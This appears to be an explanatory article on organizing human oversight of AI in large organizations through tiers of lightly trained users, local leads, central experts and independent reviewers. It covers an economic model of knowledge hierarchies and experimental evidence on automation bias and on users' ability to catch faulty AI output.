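# Tiered expertise for overseeing AI in large organizations

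## Who oversees AI in a large organization, and what each group does

Tiered expertise is a way of organizing human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in a large organization. Many employees with a little training check the AI output they use in their own work and pass the problems they cannot settle to a small number of specialists. "Human oversight" has no single agreed meaning. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and stepping in when needed to reduce the risks of using it for a particular task. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Effective oversight often requires several people at different ranks, and Gaube and colleagues want each person's role to be explicit.

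Large organizations spread the work of oversight because they have too few experts to check every AI output. In an invented insurance company, 4,000 office staff use an AI assistant to draft letters, summarize claims files and look up policy terms. If each of them takes 15 outputs a day from the assistant, that makes 60,000 outputs a day. An expert who needs five minutes to check one properly can check 72 in six hours, so checking everything would take more than 800 experts. The company has twelve, who could check about one output in seventy if they dropped all their other work. Even with thirty-second checks, the company would need more than eighty experts, and such a quick check is of little use when the expert has never seen the claim.

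AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, make human oversight harder. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. The FSB considers it impractical for humans to monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows.

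### Four tasks and four groups

Oversight has four tasks: noticing a fault, diagnosing it, deciding what to do about it, and correcting it. Suppose the insurer's assistant drafts a letter that refuses a claim under an exclusion the customer's policy does not contain. A claims handler familiar with the policy notices the error. Diagnosis means finding out whether it happened once or the assistant has been using last year's policy wording for every customer. Someone then has to decide whether to fix the one letter, stop using the assistant for that product, or reopen claims the company has already refused. Correction could mean rewriting a letter in two minutes or working on the company's document store for a month.

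Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence as a loop in which overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. In the second step, overseers assess how much harm a fault could do. Diagnosis, as used here, also covers the fault's cause, which an ordinary user usually cannot see.

Four groups share these tasks. Lightly trained users are staff who work with AI output every day and have had hours or days of training in its faults. Local leads sit in the same business unit, have some extra training, and take questions from colleagues before the central experts do. Central experts are the small group with deep knowledge of the AI systems. Independent reviewers are experts who did not build the system and do not profit from its use, and who examine it critically. The usual division looks roughly like this:

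| | Noticing | Diagnosing | Deciding | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly trained users | Faults in single outputs | Rarely beyond the case in hand | Use, fix or discard the output; pass it on or not | Rewrite the output |
| Local leads | The same complaint from several colleagues | Tell misuse of the tool from a fault in it | Answer, or send to the central experts | Warn the unit, change local instructions |
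| Central experts | Patterns in logs and samples | Find the cause | Propose a repair or a restriction | Change the system or press the supplier to |
| Independent reviewers | Weaknesses that show up in tests | Check the builders' explanation | Judge whether the system is fit for its use | Confirm that others made the repair |

A hospital example from Gaube and colleagues divides oversight in a similar way. An AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The radiologist catches a wrong result and overrides it for that patient, while clinical safety officers look for patterns across many patients. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead can suspend it and report the trouble to the supplier. One person may fill several of these roles, but problems start when nobody has settled who fills which. In a hiring example from the same researchers,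 there were two official overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

Noticing is the hardest of the four tasks to move to a higher tier. The central experts can find faults that only appear in aggregate, such as a system that treats one group of customers worse than another across thousands of decisions. But they don't know, as the handler does, that this customer's policy lacks that exclusion. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper with no measurements of its own, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to "double-check" everything, but the tools they would need to do so barely exist. The insurer's figures are consistent with this argument, since most outputs there go unchecked unless users check them.

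### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. A human on the loop monitors a system that goes ahead by default, and has the power to intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of new guidance for US bank examiners, gives nearly the same definitions and adds that the monitor needs both the authority and the practical ability to step in. The FSB suggests human approval when accuracy matters more than speed, such as for a health insurance claim. Its example of on-the-loop oversight is a chatbot that answers routine questions and alerts staff when a customer sounds frustrated.

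*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a cleaner test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output takes effect, the person is in the loop. If the output takes effect anyway, the person is on the loop. A system that waits for a click can look almost identical on screen to one that allows a short time for a veto, but the first puts the person in the loop and the second puts them on it.

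What overseers can change also depends on when they act. Someone watching live can stop an output, while someone who reads the logs once a week can only change what the system does later. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) work after the fact, reading records of chats between students and an AI and giving structured feedback on its answers. Baum and Laux also count people as overseers if they set limits in advance on what a system may do and can revise those limits after seeing how it behaves.

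Their more contentious claim is that approving outputs does not in itself make someone an overseer. They argue that a person who must click "approve" on every item is just a step in the process, and that the click protects nobody once it becomes routine. The FSB does list approval as a form of oversight, but it also advises firms to investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. For the insurer, the terminology matters less than what it accepts as evidence, since a log of 60,000 approvals does not show that anyone read 60,000 outputs.

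In practice the same person often holds both positions. The claims handler is in the loop for each letter, because no letter goes out until the handler sends it. The company also expects the handler to report faults in the tool, which the handler relies on to finish the day's letters. Baum and Laux see a conflict of interest in this, and a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. One remedy they propose is a second layer of people who don't run the process and who review its overall pattern, which makes a case for tiers even where experts are plentiful.

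Industry interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that human approval is the default today, and many expected a move towards monitoring. One, discussing the energy industry, described keeping people in the loop at first and removing them step by step as confidence in the system grows. In defence, by contrast, another interviewee's national law holds humans responsible for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes, as FStech reported in *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Removing the approval step also means that no one is certain to see each output.

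### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Whichever position a checker stands in, the job resembles what psychologists call signal detection, and Gaube and colleagues treat it as such: the checker looks for cues that something is wrong and has to tell them from harmless oddities. Two numbers describe the result. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that a checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the checker flags. Here are some invented counts for a handler who has read 1,000 of the assistant's letters:

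| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty letters | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound letters | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All letters | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 60% (30 of 50 faulty letters), and the false-alarm rate is 10% (95 of 950 sound letters). Only 30 of the 125 flags, about a quarter, point to a real fault. This doesn't mean the handler is careless. Sound letters outnumber faulty ones by nineteen to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones.

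Neither rate means much alone, since a handler who flags everything detects every fault. Plain accuracy is a worse measure, because this handler, who judged 885 letters correctly, scores 88.5%, while a colleague who never flagged anything would score 95%.

The company can't get these numbers from its own records either. It can see the 125 flags, but the 20 faulty letters that went out are among the 875 that nobody flagged, and the only way to find them is to have someone check a sample of those 875.

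A checker can also miss a fault for different reasons. According to Gaube and colleagues, the relevant cues have to be available, and the checker has to spot them and read them correctly. A handler might have no access to the policy text, skim past the exclusion, or see the mismatch and assume that the assistant has a newer version. Training can help with skimming and with the wrong assumption, but not with a lack of access.

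### Expertise, authority and risk

Words like "tier" and "level" can refer to three different rankings. The first ranks people by what they know. The FSB describes a ranking of this kind, with basic AI training for all staff and specialist training for developers, validators, risk managers and auditors. The second ranks people by what they are authorized to do, such as halting a system or restricting its use. The third ranks AI systems by how much harm they could cause, which helps determine how much expert attention each system gets.

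A technically complex AI system is not necessarily riskier than a simple one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, suggested in a framework issued for its examiners on 4 November 2026 that systems be classified by their potential consequences, how much agency people hand over to them, and the degree of human oversight. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The riskier system might then be the one that ordinary staff understand best, and it needs somebody with the authority to block a payment.

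Expertise and authority can just as easily belong to different people. A senior manager at the insurer might be able to switch the assistant off for the whole claims department but be unable to tell a correct refusal letter from a wrong one. A junior analyst might know that the assistant is citing an outdated exclusion but have no power to stop it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) identifies four conditions that an effective overseer must meet, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates: causal power, epistemic access (knowing what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. The manager lacks epistemic access and the analyst lacks causal power, so neither can oversee the assistant alone.

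The manager's case is easier to overlook because the manager looks like the overseer on an organization chart. Without help, such a manager will go by complaint numbers, cost, or whoever argued last. Gaube and colleagues warn about cases like the analyst's, where structures make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

Escalation means passing a suspected problem to someone with more knowledge or more authority. It has to address both gaps, but the person with the knowledge is often not the person with the authority. If the analyst reports only to the manager, the manager cannot judge whether the report is right. A central expert may agree with the analyst but be unable to stop the letters. The company can link the two by sending the expert's confirmation straight to the manager. It can also give the analyst limited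 authority, such as the right to hold a batch of letters until an expert has reviewed it. Even then, a manager with a daily target for letters sent may have too little incentive to stop them. The FSB asks for overseers with enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene".

### The three lines model

Many organizations already use the three lines model, a scheme of internal control that looks like a ladder of expertise but isn't one. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the model, and its *Statements of Position* include a version updated on 8 July 2026, which Mims (2026) summarizes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. Business units are the first line and own the risks of what they do. Specialist risk functions are the second line and advise, monitor and challenge the business units. Internal audit is the third line and gives independent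 assurance without making management decisions.

The lines sort people by their responsibility for a risk and their independence from it, not by how much they know about it. The engineers who built the insurer's assistant may be in the first line and know far more about it than any auditor. At Bank of England roundtables with regulated firms in late 2025, participants described second-line functions as cautious about AI. The Bank of England (2026) gave bottlenecks in AI skills as one possible reason.

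Lightly trained users and local leads belong to the first line. Central experts belong to the first line if they build systems and the second if they assess them. Independent reviewers come from the second or third line, and they need the skill to find a system's faults and enough standing to get it changed. The FSB insists that testing, risk management and audit stay separate from development teams. If the insurer's twelve experts built the assistant, the company has to find its independent reviewers elsewhere.

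## The economic case for a few experts and many generalists

The insurer's twelve experts can serve 4,000 office staff only if the staff settle most problems without them. The economist Luis Garicano modelled this kind of division of labour in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), where workers can ask more knowledgeable colleagues for help with problems. He showed that when it is hard to find out who knows the answer, a firm does well to have many workers handle the common problems and a few specialists handle the exceptions. With some added assumptions, a company can use his model to estimate how many experts it needs and how much to spend on training everyone else, but the model rests on premises that AI output does not always satisfy.

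### How the hierarchy arises

Each worker in the model meets one problem per unit of time and produces something only if somebody solves it. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of the research that grew out of the model, orders the problems from most to least common. A worker with knowledge z can solve every problem up to point z in that order, and F(z) is the share of all problems this covers. Because the common problems come first, each additional unit of knowledge adds less to F(z) than the one before.

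Learning costs c per unit of the line. If each solved problem is worth 1, a worker with nobody to ask picks the z that maximizes F(z) − c·z, which means learning until the next problem is too rare to justify the cost. If all workers are alike, they all stop at the same point, and nobody can solve the problems beyond it. The firm could teach everyone to solve the rare problems, but each worker would hardly ever use that knowledge.

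Letting workers ask an expert is cheaper. Each question takes h units of the expert's time, where h is less than 1. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) points out that the expert loses this time even without knowing the answer, because the worker still has to explain the problem and the expert still has to diagnose it.

This cost determines who should learn what. Suppose experts can solve some common problems, and the workers who ask them can solve an equal number of rare ones. If they swapped this knowledge, learning costs would stay the same, since each group would know as many problems as before. Together they could still solve the same problems, but workers would get stuck less often, so experts would spend less time answering questions. The firm can keep making such swaps until workers know the common problems, experts know the exceptions,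 and their knowledge doesn't overlap. There can be several layers of experts, each smaller than the one below and each passing up the problems it cannot solve.

This assumes that a stuck worker can't tell who has the answer. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg note in the 2005 paper that if problems were easy to label, workers would take each one straight to the right specialist and the firm would not need a hierarchy. The layers exist to keep easy questions away from the people who know the most.

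### The expert's time limit

An expert has one unit of time to spend. If n users each meet one problem per unit of time and cannot solve a share 1 − F(z) of them, the expert gets n·(1 − F(z)) questions, and each takes h. The expert can keep up as long as

1 ≥ h·n·(1 − F(z))

To apply this to AI oversight, the unit of time can be an eight-hour working day, and a "problem" can be a wrong or doubtful AI output that someone has to work out how to handle. With h = 0.05, a question takes 24 minutes, so an expert can answer 20 a day. If each user has one problem a day and users solve 80% of them themselves, 100 users send 20 questions a day, which one expert can answer. Raising the share that users solve to 90% halves the experts' work, so one expert can support 200 users. At 95%, one expert can support 400.

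The insurer's twelve experts could answer 240 questions a day. If each of the 4,000 staff met one problem a day, the staff would have to solve 94% of the problems without help. If they solved only 90%, the experts would get 400 questions a day, and the company would need twenty experts.

These are averages. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005) acknowledge that problems arriving at random could cause congestion and queues, which their model leaves out. An expert whose average day is exactly full will fall behind on busy days and have no spare time to catch up.

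### Training or experts: a worked budget

A company can use the time limit to work out how many experts it needs for a given level of user skill, but not what level of skill is worth paying for. The example below uses invented figures and a simplified version of the cost problem in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey. It assumes that experts can solve everything that reaches them and that their pay is fixed, whereas in the full model pay rises with knowledge.

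Let F(z) = 1 − e^(−λz), an exponential curve that some versions of the model also use. The parameter λ sets how quickly training pays off. With λ = 1, the first unit of training enables a user to solve 63% of problems, the second unit covers 63% of what remains, and so on. Training costs c per unit per year, including refresher courses and lost working time, and an expert costs W per year. The yearly cost per user is then

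c·z + h·W·e^(−λz)

The first term is the user's training and the second is the user's share of the experts' pay. More training raises the first and lowers the second. The total is lowest at the point where one more dollar of training saves exactly one dollar of expert time, which happens when

share of problems escalated = e^(−λz) = c/(λ·h·W)

Take c = $2,000, W = $200,000, h = 0.05 and λ = 1. The share is 2,000/10,000, or 20%. With 10,000 users, that makes 2,000 questions a day, which takes 100 experts. The table compares this with other choices the company could make:

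| Share escalated | Experts | Expert pay | Training | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no training) | 500 | $100.0m | $0 | $100.0m |
| 40% | 200 | $40.0m | $18.3m | $58.3m |
| 20% | 100 | $20.0m | $32.2m | $52.2m |
| 10% | 50 | $10.0m | $46.1m | $56.1m |
| 5% | 25 | $5.0m | $59.9m | $64.9m |

Costs change little near the minimum. A company at 10% pays about 7% more than it has to, and one at 40% pays about 12% more. Nobody will know c or λ precisely, but moderate errors in estimating them should add little to the cost. Having no training at all is much more expensive.

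If h doubles to 0.10, perhaps because the AI system is harder to diagnose, each question takes 48 minutes and the best share to escalate falls by half, to 10%. The experts get half as many questions but spend twice as long on each, so the company still needs 100 of them. The total cost rises to about $66 million, and the whole increase goes into training. If better diagnostic tools instead halve h to 0.025, the company can escalate 40% of problems and save on training, but it still needs 100 experts. For N users, the number of experts is N·c/(λ·W), which does not depend on h.

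That result depends on the exponential curve and on some training being worthwhile. If h falls to 0.01, or just under five minutes per question, the formula gives a share of 100%. Training is then no longer worthwhile, and any further fall in h does reduce the number of experts.

### Evidence from firms

The budget formula predicts that easier communication (a lower h) moves problems up to the experts, and easier learning (a lower c) moves them down to the workers. The survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describes a study of about 1,000 firms by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that found this pattern. Network technology was associated with less autonomy for workers and plant managers, while planning and design software was associated with more. Bloom and colleagues did not claim that the technology caused the difference.

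Law offices closely resemble the model, with associates doing the routine work and partners the harder work. In *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard (2016) used 1992 census data on 9,283 American law offices to estimate the value of this arrangement. They compared each office's actual revenue with an estimate of what it would earn if partners and associates each took a representative share of its problems and never worked together. Actual revenue averaged $227,000 per lawyer, against an estimated $175,000 at most without the hierarchy, so the hierarchy raised output by at least 30%. The median gain was 26%, and the 90th percentile was 58%.

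The estimate depends on how much time coordination takes. Garicano and Hubbard inferred this by comparing what partners were willing to pay for an additional associate with the revenue each lawyer brought in. They found that in a general-practice office, a partner's first associate increases the time to which the partner's knowledge applies by 64%, compared with 100% if there were no coordination costs. They call the 30% gain a lower bound because their method probably understates the cost of hiring associates. Multiplying the most uncertain part of that cost by ten raises the gain only to 40%.

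*The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* (2016), the journal version, describes the effect as "substantial but not dramatic", because lawyers' problems are diverse and the solutions tend to be customized. An AI assistant that repeats one fault in hundreds of letters gives its experts less varied problems than lawyers face, so the gain from a hierarchy could be larger, though this is an extrapolation from lawyers in 1992.

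Evidence from manufacturing covers many more firms but tests the model less directly. Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, studied the large majority of French manufacturers between 2002 and 2007, using job categories to sort employees into up to four layers. Higher layers generally earned more and worked fewer total hours, though hours fell at every step up in only 56.5% of four-layer firms. When a firm expanded by adding a layer, average pay in its existing layers fell, and when it expanded without adding one, average pay rose. The model predicts both results because a new top layer takes over the rarest problems, so everyone below can know less, while expanding without a new layer requires everyone to know more. Firms lowered average pay mainly by changing who worked there, often hiring less experienced people, rather than by cutting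 individual wages. The study uses pay as a stand-in for knowledge, and its design cannot show that reorganizing caused the changes.

Portuguese data come closer to a causal answer. *Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms* (Caliendo, Mion and colleagues, 2020) looked at firms that added a management layer in response to an outside change in demand or productivity. The firms' productivity rose by about 6% measured in quantities but fell by about 3% measured in revenue, which implies that they charged lower prices.

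There is decent evidence that knowledge hierarchies exist and raise output. However, none of these studies counts unnoticed mistakes. If a law office gives a client bad advice and the client pays the bill, the fee still adds to the office's measured output.

### How well the premises fit AI oversight

The 2005 version of the model assumes that knowledge is cumulative, so an expert knows everything a worker knows and more. That isn't true at the insurer, where a claims handler may know the policies far better than an engineer who understands how the assistant retrieves them. *The Turing Valley* (2024) argues that when knowledge is tacit and has many dimensions, nobody can rank people and AI systems on a single scale, but by combining what they know they may solve problems that neither could solve alone. The same is true of the handler and the engineer. If the handler sends up a ticket without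 explaining the case, it may reach an engineer who knows less about it and will spend h on it without solving the problem.

The premise that problems are hard to label holds for only some AI faults. If the assistant puts one customer's address in another customer's letter, any handler can see that the privacy team should deal with it and can report it to them directly. A refusal letter that cites the wrong exclusion is harder to place, because the cause could be an outdated document, a badly worded instruction, a fault in the underlying model, or the handler's own misreading. Local leads and central experts are most useful for problems like this.

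The model assumes that every unsolved problem reduces output by one unit. The swap argument depends on this assumption because it ranks problems only by how often they occur. But an AI fault that discloses someone's medical history to a stranger can do more damage than thousands of clumsy letters. Organizations therefore shouldn't choose what users learn by frequency alone. Users should be able to recognize certain rare faults even if only an expert can deal with them.

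The model also assumes that no problem comes up twice, so an expert's answer helps only the person who asked. In this respect, AI oversight is easier than in the model. If the assistant is using last year's policy wording, a hundred handlers may report the same fault, and an expert can resolve every report by repairing the document store, provided someone notices that the reports belong together. But an update to a shared system can also change overnight which faults are common. Users who could solve 90% of problems last month may then solve far fewer, even though their own ability hasn't changed.

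Checking an AI output also takes time, even for someone who knows the subject, whereas in the 2005 model anyone with enough knowledge solves a problem instantly. A member of the insurer's staff who spent five minutes on each of 15 outputs would spend 75 minutes a day on checking. Across 4,000 staff, that is 5,000 hours a day, which the hierarchy spreads over more people but doesn't reduce. If the company gives users the training but not the 75 minutes, they won't catch the faults they were trained to find.

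### Knowing when to ask

The most important premise for AI oversight is that workers know when they cannot solve a problem. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg write in a footnote to their survey that such a worker "only knows that she does not know the solution". She may have no idea what kind of problem it is or who could help, but she knows she is stuck, so she asks for help.

This is reasonable for many kinds of work. In the survey's example, a worker who can't program a robot ends up with a robot that doesn't move. The model also fits AI failures that are just as visible well, such as when the assistant returns an error message or leaves half the letter blank. But when the assistant invents an exclusion, the handler gets a complete, well-written letter. Unless something looks wrong, the handler has no reason to ask anyone, and the company records the letter as finished work.

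Several economists have since added AI to the model, as in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023). In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) focus on the difficulty of spotting errors. They argue that older rule-based software either produced a correct result or failed visibly, while the errors of generative AI look like correct output to anyone without expertise in the subject. In their model, workers can check outputs only within their own area of knowledge. This links the ability to spot an error with the ability to correct it, which Garicano could treat separately. A handler often needs the same knowledge to see that the letter is wrong as to correct it.

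A small change to the time limit shows what follows. Let r be the share of unsolvable problems that users recognize as problems. Only those lead to questions, so the limit becomes

1 ≥ h·n·(1 − F(z))·r

Garicano's model assumes r = 1, meaning that users recognize every problem they can't solve. If the 10,000 users in the budget example solve 80% of their problems but recognize only half of the rest, 2,000 problems a day are beyond them. They ask experts about 1,000 of these, enough to occupy 50 experts, and the other 1,000 go unnoticed. At a second company, users solve 90% of their problems and recognize all the rest. They also ask 1,000 questions a day and need 50 experts, so only a sample of unflagged outputs would show the difference between the two companies.

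Training also seems less worthwhile when users are worse at recognizing problems they can't solve, so a company may budget too little for it. If users ask about only half of these problems, each one appears to take half as much expert time. In the formula, this doubles the share that seems best to escalate, from 20% to 40%. A company that looks only at its training and expert bills would therefore cut training from about $3,200 to about $1,800 per user. Its users would then meet 4,000 problems a day that they couldn't solve, and 2,000 of those would go unnoticed.

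Including the cost of missed faults reverses this. With 250 working days a year, a question in the example costs $40 of expert time. Suppose an unnoticed fault costs an average of $200 in complaints, corrections and compensation. If users recognize half of the problems they can't solve, each problem they can't solve costs $120 on average, three times the figure used in the original budget. The best share of problems to leave beyond users' ability then falls by two-thirds, to just under 7%, and the training budget rises to about $5,400 per user.

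The company could also train users mainly to recognize trouble, without teaching them to resolve it. If this raised r from one half to 1 in the first company, its experts would get 2,000 questions a day, and it would need 100 experts, twice as many as before. The extra questions would cost $40,000 and prevent $200,000 in losses each day. A manager who saw only the growing queue might well conclude that the training had failed. These estimates depend on r, which only experiments on real users can establish.

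Even r is too simple, because people who recognize a problem don't always ask about it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on chatbots and similar tools that organizations offer, including employers' own knowledge tools, distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. People may see that an answer needs checking and rely on it anyway, or reject it without finding a specific error. A handler who doubts a letter late in the day may send it anyway, particularly if asking for help looks bad or slows down work. Another handler may rewrite the faulty paragraph without reporting it. That customer gets a correct letter, but the experts never hear about the fault, and the assistant keeps making the same mistake for other customers.

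## Can lightly trained users tell when AI output is wrong?

How much a company should spend on training depends on r, the share of problems beyond users' ability that they still recognize as problems. The economic model takes r as given, so estimates of it have to come from experiments on people who work with AI output. Many studies of AI training don't measure r. A short course can teach people that AI makes mistakes without making them better at recognizing a particular mistake, or readier to act when they do. For example, a claims handler may know that the insurer's assistant sometimes invents policy exclusions and still not recognize that the exclusion in today's letter is invented.

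### Knowing that AI makes mistakes

*Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop for internal medicine residents, doctors in specialist training. The residents asked a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, about a fictional patient, compared its answers in small groups and learned a structured method for appraising them. Afterwards, 88.6% were concerned about inaccurate AI predictions, up from 69.8%, and 79.5% felt confident appraising AI output, up from 60.4%. These figures come from anonymous surveys, with 53 responses before the workshop and 44 after, that could not be matched person by person. The surveys could not show whether the residents had become better at catching faulty output, and the extra confidence was a drawback if they had not.

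People's ratings of their own AI skills are a poor guide to their ability. *GLAT* (2024) found that students' scores on a 20-item test of knowledge about generative AI predicted how well they did on tasks with a chatbot, while their self-reported proficiency with ChatGPT did not. In *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), students who rated their own AI literacy higher tended to score lower on five factual questions. This is weak evidence, because the correlation (−0.39) was not statistically significant and the reported p-value of 0.21 implies only about a dozen students. Yet *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review, counted thirteen scales that rely on self-ratings and only three that test people. It also points out that AI agents require decisions about access and execution that earlier literacy frameworks did not need to test.

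Training can also raise self-ratings unevenly. Participants in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) learned about language models by role-playing the training of one. They rated themselves higher than a control group on understanding and applying AI, but not significantly higher on detecting AI or recognizing when it was trying to persuade them.

In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four. People with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This is a correlation, and an AI course might not produce the same effect. Still, people who overrate their answers have little reason to check them again or ask a colleague.

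### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The insurer could hardly give 4,000 office staff as much AI training as the doctors in a trial in Pakistan received. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could use their usual reference material and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

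The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered ChatGPT recommendations. For the other 22, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings for and against each one, the final choice, and sensible next steps. In the preprint, the group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered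 advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6).

These averages understate how much the errors lowered accuracy, because the second group's score includes three patients for whom the advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the second group's first-choice accuracy on the other three would have been about 62%, 29 percentage points below that of the group with unaltered advice. Most diagnoses in those cases would still have been right, some of them because the physician never looked at the recommendation.

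The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the 20 hours of training helped. It does show that doctors were still vulnerable to incorrect AI output after a course of this length.

The trial also had no group working without AI, which makes the 14-point gap harder to interpret. A wrong recommendation can mislead a doctor, but the lack of a correct one may also lower the doctor's score considerably. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a similar trial in Pakistan, in which physicians who could consult an LLM scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. All of them had taken AI training, so that trial tested access to the LLM, not the value of the training. A doctor who spotted every planted error and ignored the advice might therefore still have scored below a colleague who received correct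 advice. Qazi and colleagues probably overstate the effect of automation bias by attributing the whole 14-point gap to it.

In the same trial of LLM access, the LLM working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it, so the physicians must have made the opposite mistake of overlooking or rejecting some good advice. Training that only makes people more suspicious of AI output could make this worse.

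Medical students in one study could tell that a chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year students a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Because every student heard the lecture, its effect is unknown here too.

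### Consultants who were warned

An experiment at Boston Consulting Group did include people without training and people without AI. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) analysed data on 758 of the firm's consultants. About half developed and marketed a new shoe, a task GPT-4 was good at. The other 373 had to decide which of a fictional company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material.

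Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short training overview. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) report in the firm's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, that the training took about 30 minutes. For the brand task, the trainers showed participants an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, cautioned them against relying heavily on it, and let them practise with it on a similar problem they had just solved.

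| Brand task | Correct answer | Average time | Coherence score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Both groups with AI did clearly worse than the group without it. The difference between the two AI groups is less certain, since it is significant only at the 10% level. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the group sizes, runs from about 1 point in the overview's favour to 22 points against it. The overview may not have done harm, but there is no sign that half an hour of warnings helped on this task.

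The overview did raise average quality on the shoe task, from 5.68 to 5.86 on a ten-point scale. So the training seems to have helped people use the tool when it worked, but not to notice its failures. Candelon and colleagues suspect that the training made participants overconfident. Consistent with this, the trained consultants finished significantly faster than the untrained ones with the same tool.

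Lack of knowledge cannot explain most of the errors. More than four in five consultants working without AI solved the problem, and the groups were probably equally capable because they were randomly assigned. So people who could have solved the problem themselves accepted a wrong answer from GPT-4. Some later told the firm that they had found its reasoning very convincing.

A supervisor would have had trouble catching these mistakes by reading the recommendations. The graders who gave the coherence scores in the table did not know the right answer, and they preferred the AI-assisted texts even among wrong recommendations. If the insurer's local leads judge a letter by how well it is argued, they will tend to approve the same faulty letters that the handler failed to catch.

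The consultants used the GPT-4 of spring 2023, and current models are much stronger, so they may now handle this task correctly. The experiment also included only one problem of this kind. But stronger models still have weaknesses that their users have to find.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. People may act on a wrong suggestion, as when a claims handler sends out a policy exclusion that does not exist. They may also overlook something because the output omits it, as when the assistant's summary of a claims file leaves out a doctor's report. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the screen is false.

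Researchers first described this bias in aviation, long before generative AI, when they found that pilots with automated guidance looked less hard for other evidence. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken reading of a heart rhythm disorder in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the level without AI. This suggests that the advice misled participants rather than merely failing to help them. The same review reports that people defer more to AI when its output is difficult to verify. Showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help, and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

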